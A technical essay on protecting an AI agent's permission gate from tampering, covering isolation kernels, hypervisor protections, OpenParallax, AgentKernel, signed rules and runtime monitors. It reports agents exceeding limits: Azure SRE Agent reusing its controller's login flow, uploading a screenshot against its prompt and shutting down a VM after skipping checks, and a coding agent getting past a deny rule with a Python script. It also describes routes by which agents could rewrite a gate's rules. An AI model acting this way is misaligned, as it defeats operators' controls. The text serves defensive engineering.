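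The censor is an early validation gate. It can be simple because it doesn't have to analyze red's software, but it works only if red and black have no other connection. Even then, red could hide a little data in valid-looking headers, and Rushby says only that a censor can reduce such leaks to an acceptable level.

Rushby also gave isolation a precise form. Suppose that the machine executes an operation for red and moves from state X to state Y, and let BLACKABS be the function that picks out the part of the machine's state that black can observe. Isolation requires

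BLACKABS(X) = BLACKABS(Y).

If the reasoning component is red and the gate is black, this equation expresses tamper resistance, meaning that no operation executed for the reasoning component may change anything the gate reads.

The equation fails whenever red legitimately sends black a message. Rushby therefore "cuts" each permitted channel before attempting the proof, replacing the shared object with a separate copy for each side. If the components are then completely isolated, the permitted channels were the only ones.

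An operator cannot prove that an agent on an ordinary server has no way around the gate, but can test for one on a copy of the server. With the gate switched off, the agent should be unable to cause any effect or change any of the gate's files. If it still can, the operator has missed a channel.

A separation kernel can be very small because it does so little. The paper's working example, which ran on a PDP-11 minicomputer, occupied about 5,000 words of memory, including its data. It gave each component a fixed block of memory and did not allow direct memory access, which lets a device write to memory without going through the processor's protection. A modern general-purpose kernel can't leave out nearly as much.

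### Checks that a kernel cannot rewrite

Two widely deployed systems protect certain checks even from an attacker who controls the kernel. The first is hypervisor-protected code integrity in Windows, which Microsoft also calls memory integrity. A *hypervisor* is a layer of software beneath the kernel that can divide one computer into several isolated environments. The ordinary Windows kernel runs in one of them, and the check on new kernel code runs in another, which has a higher *virtual trust level*.

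The kernel's tables determine which memory each program can use. The hypervisor has a second set of tables beneath these, which the kernel cannot change, and can use them to mark a page of memory read-only. A page of kernel memory becomes executable only after its contents pass the check, and executable pages are never writable. The decision about what may run is made outside the normal kernel, but Microsoft notes that all kernel code still runs inside it.

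Microsoft's *Introducing Kernel Data Protection* (2020) describes applying the same barrier to data, which is closer to what a gate needs to protect its rules. It states that no software in the ordinary kernel will ever be able to modify the protected memory. That is the design, but implementations have bugs. Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2024-21431 Hypervisor-Protected Code Integrity (HVCI) Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* records one in the code-integrity feature that customers had to take action to fix.

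Apple's recent chips have a similar arrangement. The Trusted Execution Monitor enforces rules about which code may run, while the Secure Page Table Monitor controls the page tables from a higher privilege level than the kernel. Apple separated the two so that a flaw in the first does not automatically compromise the second.

An operator can get much of the same protection by running the agent in one virtual machine and the gate in another. An attacker who took over the kernel in the agent's virtual machine would still have to get through the hypervisor to reach the gate.

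### Separate machines and protected hardware

Rushby's kernel imitates separate machines, and the shop could use real ones. It could put the gate and executor on their own small server and let the agent's server connect to a single port on it. If the shop rents both servers from a cloud provider, they may be virtual machines on the same hardware, and the barrier is then the provider's hypervisor. Each request also has to cross the network, so refunds stop when the connection fails.

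An *enclave* is an area of memory that the processor protects even from the operating system. A *hardware security module* is a separate device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. Both can protect a secret from someone who controls the host, such as an intruder with administrator rights. *AgentKernel*, for example, offers an enclave as an optional place to keep the key that proves an agent's identity.

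Neither kind of hardware can check whether a request is valid unless someone programs it with rules for doing so. A security module that signs every refund request from an authenticated caller will sign fraudulent ones too. To prevent this, the refund check would have to run inside the protected hardware, or in a gate that is the only caller the hardware accepts.

### OpenParallax from launch to tool call

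OpenParallax, Fokou's open-source implementation of PARALLAX, applies the OpenSSH approach to an agent on a personal computer.

1. The user starts a single program, which launches a privileged *engine* process. The engine contains the gate and the executors for files, shell commands and network requests.
2. The engine starts the agent process, which handles the conversation with the model. It passes the agent process a random 128-bit token through an environment variable and never writes the token to disk.
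3. The agent process connects to the engine and presents the token with its first message. Each sub-agent receives its own token. The engine accepts no messages from a process without a valid one.
4. Before any conversation with the user or the model, the agent process attempts four things that its sandbox should prevent: writing a file on the host, reading a known file there, connecting to an unauthorized address, and accessing the engine through `/proc`, where Linux exposes information about running processes. If any attempt succeeds, OpenParallax refuses to start.
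5. During a task, the agent process forwards each tool call from the model to the engine. The interface lets it submit the model's responses and receive results, but offers no way to read or change the gate's rules.
6. The engine passes the call through several tiers of checks, then carries it out or refuses it.

OpenParallax's startup probes are a good idea, and developers of other systems could copy them. The probes check for a misconfigured sandbox at every launch, whereas administrators often discover one only after something has gone wrong.

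### Whether interference is impossible

Fokou attributes the gate's integrity to "the architectural impossibility of interference". This claim is most convincing when the model misbehaves but the code around it works correctly. The agent process contains no code for writing files or running commands, so a tool call from the model can only become a message to the engine. But if an attacker exploits a bug to run code in the agent process, the claim depends on the sandbox.

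The OpenParallax project describes that sandbox as "best-effort" in its documentation. On Linux, file restrictions require kernel version 5.13 and network restrictions require 6.7. On Windows, the sandbox stops the agent from starting other processes but does not restrict its file or network access. If the operating system does not support the sandbox at all, the agent starts anyway and logs that the sandbox is missing.

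This conflicts with the paper, in which a successful probe stops the launch. On an unrestricted Windows machine, at least the file probes should succeed. An operator can check which account is true of their version by launching OpenParallax on a test machine without a working sandbox. If it starts, a successful probe only produces a warning.

Even when the four probes work, they would not detect a writable folder they never try or a permission that an administrator adds an hour later. An operator can add a probe for each route in the inventory and repeat the probes while the system runs. The agent process also reports its own probe results, which is reasonable at launch, before it has received any untrusted text. For later probes, a separate program needs to check the results.

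The token only stops unrelated programs from posing as the agent. It doesn't protect against a compromised agent, which already has a valid token. Other programs running under the same account may also be able to read the token, because operating systems often let an account inspect the environment variables of its own processes.

The largest weakness is the engine, which Fokou acknowledges is a single trust anchor. OpenSSH's monitor has 900 lines of its own code, while OpenParallax's engine contains the gate, all the executors, browser automation, a client for outside tool servers, a web server and a text classifier. The engine parses tool calls from an agent it treats as hostile, along with data from websites and tool servers. Fokou wrote it in Go, which prevents many memory errors, but the classifier relies on a native library loaded into the same process. A bug in any of this code could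 expose the gate.

Approved shell commands are another way around the barrier. The sandbox encloses the agent process, but the commands are run by the engine, which has full access to the host. Fokou concedes that the gate checks the command that starts a script but not the script's contents. A script the agent wrote could therefore change the gate's files unless something else confines it.

OpenParallax thus makes it much harder for a model to interfere with its gate, but calling this "impossible" is an overstatement. The natural fix is to divide the engine again, so that the gate runs in its own small process and each executor runs in a separate process with only the permissions it needs.

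### AgentKernel's privileged daemon

*AgentKernel* uses a *daemon* (a background program) with administrator rights to enforce limits on tools. Before a tool runs, the daemon works out which files, network addresses and domain-name lookups the tool may use, then installs this allowlist in the Linux kernel through eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs there. The limits apply to every process the tool starts, and the daemon pauses any process that violates them. The agent cannot remove the limits without kernel privileges.

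AgentKernel combines permissions by intersection:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx

The effective permissions, S_eff, are those that the developer, the operator and the current context all allow. If the developer of the shop's refund tool permits connections to two payment providers and the shop permits only one, the tool can connect to only that one. A careless setting by either party cannot give the tool more access than the other allows.

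A process can send a message before the daemon pauses it, so an operator should confirm that the kernel refuses a forbidden operation before the operation takes effect. A library embedded in the agent's program shares a process with the agent. *AgentKernel* criticises other tools for this weakness, yet describes its own protection as impossible to bypass even if the system runs as an embedded library. Running the daemon as a separate service avoids the problem.

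The paper concedes that its trusted computing base is large. The base includes a remote identity registry, the local daemon, the kernel's eBPF system, and language models that help classify content and judge actions. The models are the most troubling part because they cannot meet Anderson's size condition. The paper leaves measurements of speed and security under realistic workloads to future work. eBPF also has limited availability on macOS and Windows.

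### How Azure SRE Agent moved its controls

Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for operating cloud systems, started with the weakest arrangement in the table. Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal write in *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026) that the code the model wrote ran on the same machine as the reasoning loop, the controls and the credentials.

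In an early test with no attacker involved, the agent's GitHub access token expired. The agent read the source code of the program that controlled it, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens to its own disk. In another case, also without an attacker, the agent had to interpret a screenshot but had no image-reading tool, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free text-recognition service on the public internet. Its prompt prohibited this, but the network allowed it.

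Microsoft then kept the reasoning loop and the controls in a trusted runtime, and moved the tools and any code the model writes to a *microVM*, a lightweight virtual machine that starts quickly. Each agent has its own microVM, with a narrow interface to the runtime. The engineers chose microVMs over containers because containers share the host's kernel. By default, a boundary outside the microVM blocks outgoing connections.

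Programs inside the microVM receive placeholders instead of real credentials, much as with Claude Code's optional setting, but the proxy outside is stricter. It checks that the placeholder belongs to the current tool call and that both the operation and the destination match, then adds a short-lived credential to that one request. When a token expires, the agent no longer has any reason or means to obtain a new one itself.

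Microsoft's barrier confines the code that the model writes but leaves the reasoning loop on the trusted side, where a bug in handling the model's output could expose the controls. OpenParallax instead confines the reasoning loop and runs approved commands from the trusted side. A system could use both barriers by putting the reasoning loop and the model's code in separate sandboxes, with the gate between them.

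The agent once had instructions to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. When the logging service failed after the third check, the agent shut one down anyway because the case resembled an earlier one. Stronger isolation would not have prevented this, because the agent had the authority to shut down machines. At the time of the article, a person had to approve every change, and the system blocked deletions. Microsoft also reports that it later found an action that one tool blocked but another execution channel still allowed.

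Operators should also check the network setting. In its undated documentation for the product, Microsoft lists "Unrestricted" as the default network mode but recommends it only for short-lived development and testing. Depending on the version, a customer may have to turn on the restriction that would have prevented the screenshot upload.

### Conditions to check before relying on the barrier

Most isolation failures come from something the gate and the agent share. The operator should first check that the two run under different user accounts and that the agent's account has no way to switch to the gate's. If the process list shows the same user name for both, ordinary file permissions do not separate them, and the operator should create a new account for the gate and make it the owner of the gate's files.

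A shared folder can let an agent bypass the barrier even when the agent runs in a virtual machine. Operators often share a host folder with the virtual machine so that the agent can edit a project. If the gate reads its settings from that folder, the agent can change them without attacking the hypervisor. Operators can find this overlap by comparing the list of shared folders with the files that the gate opens. The virtual machine should get read-only access to those files, or a separate copy of them.

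Helper programs are harder to spot. The service that starts containers, or the one that installs updates, usually has administrator rights. An agent that can send such a service arbitrary commands in effect has those rights too. The warning sign is an agent account in a group that controls the service. The operator should remove the account from the group or, if the agent needs the helper, limit the helper to a few fixed requests, as OpenSSH does.

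An operator may not learn of a kernel or hypervisor flaw until the vendor publishes an advisory. Installing updates promptly helps, as does running the gate on a different kernel from the agent's. If the gate runs in an enclave, the operator must also consider who has physical access to the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with such access to a server could use inexpensive equipment to defeat the memory protection of enclaves from major chip makers.

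### Large trusted bases and AI-assisted audits

Old, widely used software still contains serious flaws, and AI now helps people find them. PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites, first appeared in 1995, and its developers were still fixing critical flaws in 2024, such as CVE-2024-4577.

Like PHP, kernels and hypervisors are large and old, and people can use AI to search them for flaws too. An operator should expect more urgent fixes for everything in the trusted computing base and assume that some attackers will learn of a flaw before the fix is in place. The larger the base, the more often this will happen. AI also helps the owner of a small gate, which is small enough to audit in full and audit again after every change.

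The shop's website may well run on PHP, and a flaw in PHP could expose the gate and the payment key if both are on the web server. The shop should move the gate and executor to a small machine that runs nothing else, and run the agent's shell commands in a virtual machine. An attacker who broke into the website could then deface it or steal its data, but would still have to get a refund request past the gate.

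## Protecting the rules, keys and settings the gate relies on

Running the gate in its own process, under its own account, keeps the reasoning component from rewriting the gate's code. But even with its code unchanged, the gate can give a wrong verdict if someone changes a setting it reads, such as the refund limit that the agent could once edit in the website folder. Changing the clock can also change the verdict if a rule allows refunds for only 30 days after purchase.

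### The two-set test

To find such weaknesses, an operator can write down two sets. D contains everything the gate's verdict depends on: the code, the rules, lists of approved values, keys, the clock, any state the gate keeps between requests, and the channel that delivers updates to all of them. W contains everything the reasoning component can write, directly or indirectly. The gate resists tampering if

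D ∩ W ⊆ {proposed action} ∪ U,

where U is the data that the gate treats as untrusted. In other words, only the proposed action and untrusted data may lie in both sets. A customer's email can belong to U, provided that no rule accepts a statement in it as true.

Drawing up W takes the most work because of *indirect write access*, the ability to change something through another component that acts on the agent's output. The operator starts with the files, database fields and messages that the agent can write itself, then finds each program that reads any of them and adds whatever that program writes as a result. The operator repeats this with the added items until a pass adds nothing new. The chain can also include people, so if an employee copies refund limits from a report that the agent drafted, those limits are in W.

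The table applies the test to the shop. In this example, the gate now also enforces a 30-day return period and a daily refund total, and customers with expired cards can get refunds to bank accounts on an approved list.

| What the verdict depends on | How the agent might change it | What the shop should do |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's program | Through the updater, if it installs from a code repository the agent can write to | Remove that access |
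| 100-dollar limit | No known route, now that the file is outside the website folder | Repeat the test whenever the agent gets a new tool |
| Card number in the order records | With a tool for correcting customers' details, if it can edit that field | Block edits to the field |
| Approved bank accounts | Through a nightly refresh from a file in the website folder | Find another source for the list |
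| Clock | With a shell command, if the agent's account may set the time | Remove that permission |
| Today's refund total | By deleting entries from a log it can edit | Keep the total in the gate's own storage |
| Proposed amount | It writes the amount itself | Nothing, because the gate checks it |

Secret keys need protection from being read, as well as changed. If the gate signs its approvals with a secret key, an agent that can read the key can forge an approval.

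### A refund account that reaches the list overnight

The list of bank accounts is the overlap an operator is most likely to miss. The list belongs to the gate's account and the agent cannot open it, so an operator who checks file permissions will find nothing wrong. But every night a job rebuilds the list from `returns.csv`, where the website's returns form stores customers' bank details. That file is in the website folder, which the agent edits. If the agent changes an account number there, perhaps while merging duplicate entries, the gate will approve refunds to the wrong account the next day.

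As with the altered refund limit, the gate's log will look normal, but the list's history will contain an account that no employee verified. Moving the file out of the website folder would not be enough, because the agent could still fill in the returns form with its web-request tool. The shop needs a source that the agent cannot influence. For example, an employee could confirm each new account with the customer by phone and enter it from a computer the agent cannot reach.

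Large organizations can have the same problem with their update channels. GitHub's *Enterprise managed-settings.json is generally available* (2026) describes how a company can set rules for the coding assistant Copilot in one central file. Copilot fetches the file from GitHub's server whenever a user signs in, keeps it in memory and refreshes it hourly. For the settings it supports, the file overrides users' own settings files, so an agent that edits files on a developer's laptop cannot loosen the company's rules. But the central file is in a code repository, so a coding agent with permission to merge changes there could change the rules on every laptop in the company.

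### Whether a model may draft the rules

The two-set test concerns the agent that the gate controls. Mellafe Zuvic is stricter and requires that no part of the policy come from any model's output, directly or indirectly, at any stage. This excludes rules that a model drafts before deployment and values that a model supplies at the start of a session or during a refresh. The policy must also stay fixed for the whole conversation. Mellafe Zuvic argues that letting a model set its own limits makes the check circular, because the injected text that corrupts a proposed call could also corrupt the limits.

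Many developers instead let a model write configuration and have a person review it. *Claude Code deny rules* (Bell Main, 2026) shows both the value and the weakness of this practice. A permission rule kept blocking legitimate edits to a security training course. Bell Main guessed that a content-safety rule was too strict and told an agent to loosen it. The agent traced the real cause, and a second agent, acting as a security reviewer, found several gaps that the original rules did not cover. The models understood the configuration better than the person did, so the person would have been poorly placed to catch a bad change if a model had proposed one.

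Mellafe Zuvic's requirement is most convincing for values such as bank account numbers. A reviewer can judge the rule "refuse any refund above 100 dollars" by reading it, but nobody can tell from an account number alone whether it belongs to the customer. The only way to tell is by where the number came from, so account numbers should never pass through a model on their way to the gate.

The case for the ban is weaker for the logic of the rules. Taken literally, the ban would also cover a rule that a model suggested and an expert checked line by line. Most operators can reasonably accept a model's draft if the model is separate from the agent and reads none of the agent's incoming text. Before seeing the draft, the reviewer should write down the correct verdict for each of a set of sample requests, then check that the draft gives the same verdicts. An operator whose gate controls very large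 payments may still prefer the full ban, since a short set of rules takes little time to write by hand.

### Recording who wrote each rule

Rules can also change while the agent is working. *When Answering Is Administering* (2026) examines coding agents that let plug-ins and remote services answer permission prompts. An answer can also carry an update to the rules, and the update can delete a deny rule that would have blocked a later call. Claude Code's documentation states that an answer cannot override the operator's deny rules, but this holds only for each decision taken alone. The affected systems do not separate permission to answer a prompt from permission to change the rules. An operator can spot the problem when a deny rule disappears from the active rules during a session and nobody with authority over it removed it.

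The safe repair depends on whether the system records who wrote each rule. If it does not, it can accept only updates that keep every currently denied call denied. Writing N for the set of denied calls before the update and N′ for the set afterwards, this means

N ⊆ N′.

A system that records who wrote each restriction can be more flexible and let each party remove restrictions that are provably its own. The paper proves that neither limit can be relaxed safely. It also examined thirteen permission designs across ten agent systems. Predictions based on the two limits about whether the operator's restrictions would survive were correct for every design.

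Refusing these updates would affect few plug-ins. Only two of the 2,227 marketplace plug-ins in the paper's survey sent any. Relays are a bigger concern because some, including Claude Code's own Remote Control, already forward deletions of deny rules.

### Blocking writes to the gate's files

A *read-only mount* makes part of the file system unwritable for every program in the agent's environment. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents in such an environment. Only a small workspace is writable, the agent's account cannot regain administrator rights, and network traffic passes through a proxy that the agent cannot reconfigure. Child processes inherit these limits, so the agent cannot escape them by starting another program. A read-only mount prevents direct changes, but a program outside the environment can still copy data from the workspace into the gate's files, as the shop's nightly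 job does.

Some agents need to change a few of their own settings, so the operator cannot lock the whole settings file. *When the Agent Edits Its Own Limits* (2026) evaluates a narrower protection in Dispach, a program that describes each agent in a single file. The agent has a tool for changing fields in that file, but the tool blocks changes to six of them, including those that specify which folders the agent may write to, who may send it messages and which tools it may not use.

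The tool refuses even when the owner asks for the change in conversation, because it cannot tell the owner's message from a stranger's. An owner who wants to widen the limits has to edit the file directly. The protection covers only that one tool, and the paper warns operators who rely on it not to give the agent a shell.

OpenParallax has a similar protection in its compiled code, which runs before any of the operator's rules. Fokou describes four levels:

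- The agent can read the files that define its identity and tools, but cannot write to them.
- Before it can change its memory or its notes about the user, the change must pass at least the gate's pattern rules and classifier.
- Changes to two other working files, AGENTS and HEARTBEAT, need approval from a separate language model.
- The agent has no access to the main settings file, the audit log, the database or a secret token that the gate uses in its own checks.

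The compiled check follows links from one file name to another, ignores differences in capitalization and detects attempts to overwrite a whole folder. No setting can turn it off. Anyone who wants to weaken it has to replace the program, so the update channel needs protection too.

Fokou writes that this layer also protects the file containing the operator's rules, but the paper's list of protected files includes neither that file nor the downloaded classifier. An operator should try to change both files through the agent's tools on a test machine, including by running a script that opens them, since the gate does not check a script's contents.

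### Digests, signatures and old versions

A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file changes the digest. Jing computed digests of a gate's 1,635 lines of code and its 17-rule policy file, then stored them where the agent could not write. A stored digest reveals a change only when it is compared with the current file's digest, and it does not prevent the change. If the gate's launcher makes this comparison at every start and refuses to continue after a mismatch, altered rules never take effect. The agent must not be able to change the launcher or the stored digest.

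A *digital signature* removes the need to deliver a new digest after every change. The operator signs each version of the rules with a private key kept on another machine, and the gate accepts only files that pass a check with the matching public key. An agent that edits the file cannot make the gate accept the edit, but it can make the gate reject the file, which may stop all refunds. The public key is now part of D, and an agent that can replace it can sign its own rules and have the gate accept them.

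A signature does not show whether a file is current. Suppose the shop lowered its refund limit from 500 dollars to 100 in March. The February file still has a valid signature, so anyone who puts it back restores the old limit. To prevent this, the operator includes a version number in each signed file. The gate stores the highest number it has accepted and refuses any file with a lower one. If someone restores the gate's machine from an old backup, the stored number reverts too, so the operator should keep a copy of it elsewhere. An operator who wants the old rules back can sign them again under a higher number.

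None of these measures helps if the person with the signing key makes a mistake or acts dishonestly. Requiring two people to approve each change makes a bad change less likely to get through. This applies separation of duties, an old principle of financial control that also appears in NIST's catalogue of security controls. Jing cites an industry warning that this separation fails when agents can approve one another's requests. A model's review may be useful, as it was for Bell Main, but it should not count as one of the two approvals.

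### Keeping the gate's own record of events

Some rules depend on what has already happened. To enforce a daily refund total, the gate needs the amount the shop has refunded so far today, and the agent's account of that is untrusted. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separates the official record of a task's progress from the agent's claims about it. An *orchestrator*, the program that runs the task's stages in order, keeps the official record. Before the task can move on, a validator checks files on disk rather than relying on the agent's report that a stage is finished.

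Huang and colleagues designed StateGate to stop models from skipping steps in long tasks, which is a milder problem than tampering. The record is safe if only the orchestrator can write to it. The files that the validator checks are weaker evidence, because an agent with write access to the same folder can create a file that looks like finished work. For the daily total, the shop's gate should add up the payments that the executor reports as completed.

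### A safety controller left in program mode

Heavy industry also needs to keep rules from being overwritten. A *safety controller* shuts down equipment when it detects danger, such as overheating, and works independently of the computers that normally run the plant. In 2017 intruders installed malicious code, now known as Triton or Trisis, on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East.

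The controllers had a physical key switch to prevent this. According to *TRISIS Malware* (2017), an analysis by the industrial security company Dragos, the switch was in program mode, which lets engineers load new logic, while the plant was operating. In run mode, the controller would have rejected the changes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's instruction never to leave the controllers in program mode.

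The plant's operators did not notice the switch. In August 2017 several controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down safely, and an investigation then found the intruders. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the anomaly to bugs in the malicious code, so better-written code might have stayed hidden. The FBI advises plants to control changes to the key's position, audit the physical keys and show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode.

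The switch also has a "remote" position, in which the controller refuses new logic but lets outside computers change the program's variables, according to Dragos' *Value of PLC Key Switch Monitoring to Keep Critical Systems More Secure* (2021). A gate with protected code but a writable refund limit is in much the same state.

Dragos' *Ethernet Vulnerabilities in Safety Instrumented Systems (SIS)* describes flaws in the controllers' network module that an intruder could exploit with the key in any position, including run mode. Malicious code on the module could then wait until an engineer turned the key for maintenance. Dragos recommends blocking all network access to the controller except the documented connections from the engineers' workstation.

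Any temporary write access to a gate's rules is the equivalent of program mode. An administrator might make a read-only mount writable to install an update and forget to change it back. The operator can make such access expire automatically, raise an alarm while it is active, and compare the rules with the approved version when it ends.

### Rules that are intact but not in force

A rules file can be exactly as the operator wrote it and still have no effect. GitHub released a validator for Copilot's managed settings on September 25, 2026. *Is Your AI Agent Sandbox Enforced?*, by the consulting firm Convective, quotes GitHub's explanation that badly formatted files and unsupported settings can prevent the policies from being enforced. Checking the file's digest would not reveal this fault, because the file matches the approved copy.

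OpenParallax can lose part of its gate in a similar way. If the classifier is missing, the program logs one warning at the start of the session and continues with only its pattern rules. An operator who overlooks the warning will believe that both checks are running.

A validator can catch a misspelled setting, but it cannot determine which folder the operator meant to protect. Bell Main's project had two repositories, one for code and one for training content, each with a folder named `content`. A rule in the code repository, `Edit(./content/**)`, was supposed to keep Claude Code out of that repository's folder. Claude Code treats a path that begins with `./` as relative to the current folder, so when the session moved to the other repository, the rule blocked the folder where the agent was supposed to work and no longer protected the intended one. A rule meant to protect a file of secrets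 had the same fault.

The gate failed the two-set test because its verdict depended on the current folder, which the agent could change. The agent did nothing malicious, but the gate did not meet the condition for tamper resistance. The failure showed up as a false denial. The agent reported that it could not edit the folder, then made the changes with a Python script, which the rule did not cover.

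The obvious repair was to delete the dot so the path would start from the project's main folder. Bell Main did not apply it immediately because the documentation did not make fully clear which folder that would be when a session starts in one repository and works in another. The planned test tries an ordinary edit and a shell write from the main folder, a subfolder and the other repository. It also checks that the agent cannot edit its own settings or hooks, which were previously unprotected.

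### Checking the rules from the agent's side

Convective recommends starting a new agent session after every policy change and checking which rules it has loaded. The next step is to have the agent try several forbidden actions, such as reading a protected folder or contacting a blocked site. Keeping these attempts in a script makes them easy to repeat after software updates, which can also stop a rule from working.

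The shop can do the same with a test order and a dummy payment service. The gate first reports the version and digest of the rules in its memory, and a separate machine compares them with the approved copy to catch altered or outdated rules. A script running under the agent's account then requests three refunds. The gate should refuse $101 to an approved account and $5 to an unknown one, and allow $5 to an approved account. The third test is needed because a gate that refuses everything would pass the first two.

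The script should also check the reason for each refusal. If the gate refuses the 101-dollar refund because the order records are offline, the test has not shown that the limit works.

The shop should repeat these requests from every place where the agent can run. GitHub (2026), announcing managed settings for more versions of Copilot, warns that any client outside the policy is a gap. For example, Copilot's local sandbox does not apply to cloud sessions or remote machines, as Convective points out, so a successful test on a developer's laptop does not show that the same test would succeed there.

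## Writing rules the gate can decide

A rule that the agent cannot change is still useless if the gate cannot tell whether a request breaks it. The gate can check "Refund no more than 100 dollars" by comparing two numbers. "Refund only customers whose goods really arrived broken" is harder to check because it depends on the condition of an item the gate cannot see. Most rules fall between these two. For each one, the operator has to work out what information the gate needs to decide and whether it can get that information from a source the agent cannot influence.

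### Judging one request

ScopeGate, the gate that Mellafe Zuvic built, checks a request in a fixed order and refuses it at the first failure:

1. The policy must name the tool.
2. Each argument that the policy restricts must have a value from the policy's list for that argument.
3. If the tool moves money, the amount must be a finite number between zero and the tool's ceiling.
4. If the policy requires an idempotency key for the tool, the key must be present. An *idempotency key* is an identifier that lets a payment service recognise a repeated request, so that a retry does not pay twice. It has to come from the trusted program that calls the gate, since a model could invent a new key for every retry.
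5. The gate allows only requests that pass all four checks, and an error at any point counts as a refusal.

Suppose the shop's agent requests three refunds, each with a valid key. The first is 80 dollars to a bank account on the approved list. It passes every check, so the gate allows it. The second is 80 dollars to an account that is not on the list, so it fails the second check, before the gate checks the amount. The third goes to an approved account, but its amount is NaN ("not a number"), so it passes the first two checks and fails the third.

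ScopeGate's early prototype would have allowed the third refund because its rule only refused amounts above the ceiling. The corrected rule describes an acceptable amount, so it also refuses infinity, lists, and true/false values that some programming languages treat as 1 and 0. Operators can write most rules as descriptions of what to allow. If their author forgets an acceptable case, the gate wrongly denies it and somebody will notice and report the error, whereas a rule that lists what to refuse lets through whatever its author forgot.

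ScopeGate's published procedure still leaves two checks to the operator. It doesn't examine arguments that the policy leaves unrestricted. If the refund tool accepts an optional currency argument, a request for 80 Kuwaiti dinars satisfies a ceiling of 100 and pays out well over 200 dollars. The shop should list every argument the tool accepts and refuse requests that contain any other. Step 4 checks only that a key is present, so the payment service has to reject a key it has already received.

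Rules can also compare a request with the operator's own records. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) uses small Python functions that check a tool's arguments against the current state of a database. For the shop, such a function could check that the order exists, that the customer paid for it, and that nobody has refunded it. The paper found that these checks can help an agent finish its task, because the agent may be unable to recover from a wrong change to the database.

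### Typed actions and command strings

A refund request is a *typed action*, with named fields that each mean one thing. A shell command, by contrast, is a short program, and commands that look different can do the same thing. A command's effect can also change from one day to the next, because it can depend on variables set earlier, which files match a pattern, and links that make one folder's name lead to another folder.

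*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) tested a Linux gate that never reads shell syntax. The gate works on a typed record of the operation, the objects it affects, their real locations, and a digest of the program file when the command gives that file's path. An agent can submit either a structured request or a command string, which a component called the *realiser* first tries to turn into a record. The gate then returns allow, ask or deny.

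Jing's gate checks a path's real target. It follows any symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location, and determines which zone the target is in. One zone is the agent's working area, and another belongs to the administrator. Suppose the shop's agent tries to write to `images/banner.txt`, which looks like part of the website, but `images` is a link to the folder that holds the gate's rules. A check of the path's text would allow the write, but Jing's gate would find that the target is outside the working area.

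The realiser marks constructs it cannot work out in advance as undecidable, and the gate fails closed by refusing them. These include pipelines, which feed one command's output into another, and commands nested inside other commands. When commands are separated by semicolons or line breaks, the realiser splits the series and the gate checks each part, refusing the whole series if it denies any part.

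Converting text into a record is the fragile step. In one version, a malformed command failed to parse and the realiser returned an empty list of arguments. With no target to check, the gate did not deny the command, much as ScopeGate's prototype did not reject NaN. Jing repaired this by treating a parsing failure as a refusal. A second problem appeared when Jing relaxed a rule that sent every action without a file path to review, because the rule seemed too strict for commands that only print text. The rule had also been catching commands whose targets the realiser failed to extract, and after the change the gate approved one of these, a recursive deletion that it had previously sent to review. Jing then restored the strict rule whenever any argument looks like a path.

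Jing also describes what the gate cannot take into account. It evaluates each statement in a series separately, so a variable set in the first does not affect how it evaluates the second. Its records describe files, but a network request may have no file path, so an action without a path is not necessarily harmless.

Operators can avoid much of this by replacing the shell with typed tools. If the shop's agent uses the shell mainly to resize photographs and clear the website's cache, two small tools can do those jobs, and the gate no longer has to interpret shell commands.

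Coding agents usually need a shell. For them, *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) proposes running each command first and judging it afterwards. Tether executes the command in a disposable layer on top of the real file system, records its system calls, and holds its outgoing network requests at a proxy. It translates the system calls into typed actions such as read, copy and upload, then checks them against the policy. If the policy allows them, Tether applies the file changes and forwards the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

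This gives a command string most of the advantages of a typed action, but it requires a larger trusted computing base. The operator has to trust the kernel, the recording of system calls, the disposable layer, the proxy, and the code that translates system calls into actions.

### What a monitor of one run can enforce

An 80-dollar refund is within the shop's limit, so a gate that checks each refund separately would also approve twenty in a row. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that planted instructions can steer an agent into a harmful sequence of calls that each look ordinary. To catch such a sequence, the gate needs rules that take earlier calls into account.

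Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) worked out which of these rules can be enforced. It covers any mechanism that watches the steps of one run and can stop the run before a forbidden step, as reference monitors, firewalls and most operating-system protections do. P(σ) means that the policy accepts run σ. Such a mechanism can enforce the policy only if three conditions hold.

- The policy judges each run by itself. A set of runs is acceptable exactly when P(σ) is true for every σ in the set.
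- Rejection is permanent. If the policy rejects an unfinished run τ, it rejects every continuation of τ as well. The monitor cannot see the future, so it cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope of a good ending.
- Rejection happens at a definite step. If the policy rejects σ, then it already rejects the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

Policies that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*. Informally, a safety property forbids some bad event, and any violation happens at a specific moment. Schneider showed that if a policy is not a safety property, no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that policy.

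A daily cap is a safety property. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies Schneider's result to agents and gives this rule for a payment of v to recipient k on day d, where c is the cap:

spent(k, d) + v ≤ c.

The gate keeps one running total per recipient per day and takes the date from a clock the agent cannot set. The bad event is a payment that would push a total above c.

The gate cannot enforce the rule "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." However long the confirmation has been missing, the agent could still send it next, so the gate can never determine that the run has broken the rule. If the gate refused the payment in advance, it would also refuse payments in runs where the confirmation does arrive. Ray notes that a more powerful mechanism could hold the payment until the confirmation comes, but a gate that only allows or refuses cannot.

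An operator can often replace an unenforceable rule with a safety property that is close to it.

| What the shop wants | Rule the gate can enforce | What this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Refund at most 500 dollars a day to any one account | The same rule | One person with several accounts |
| Send no marketing email after a customer opts out | The same rule, using opt-outs from a record the agent cannot edit | Opt-outs that nobody recorded |
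| Follow every refund with a confirmation email | Allow no new refund while an earlier one lacks its email | The last refund may never get an email |
| Pay every approved refund within five days | None | Late payments, which a separate timer can report to an employee |
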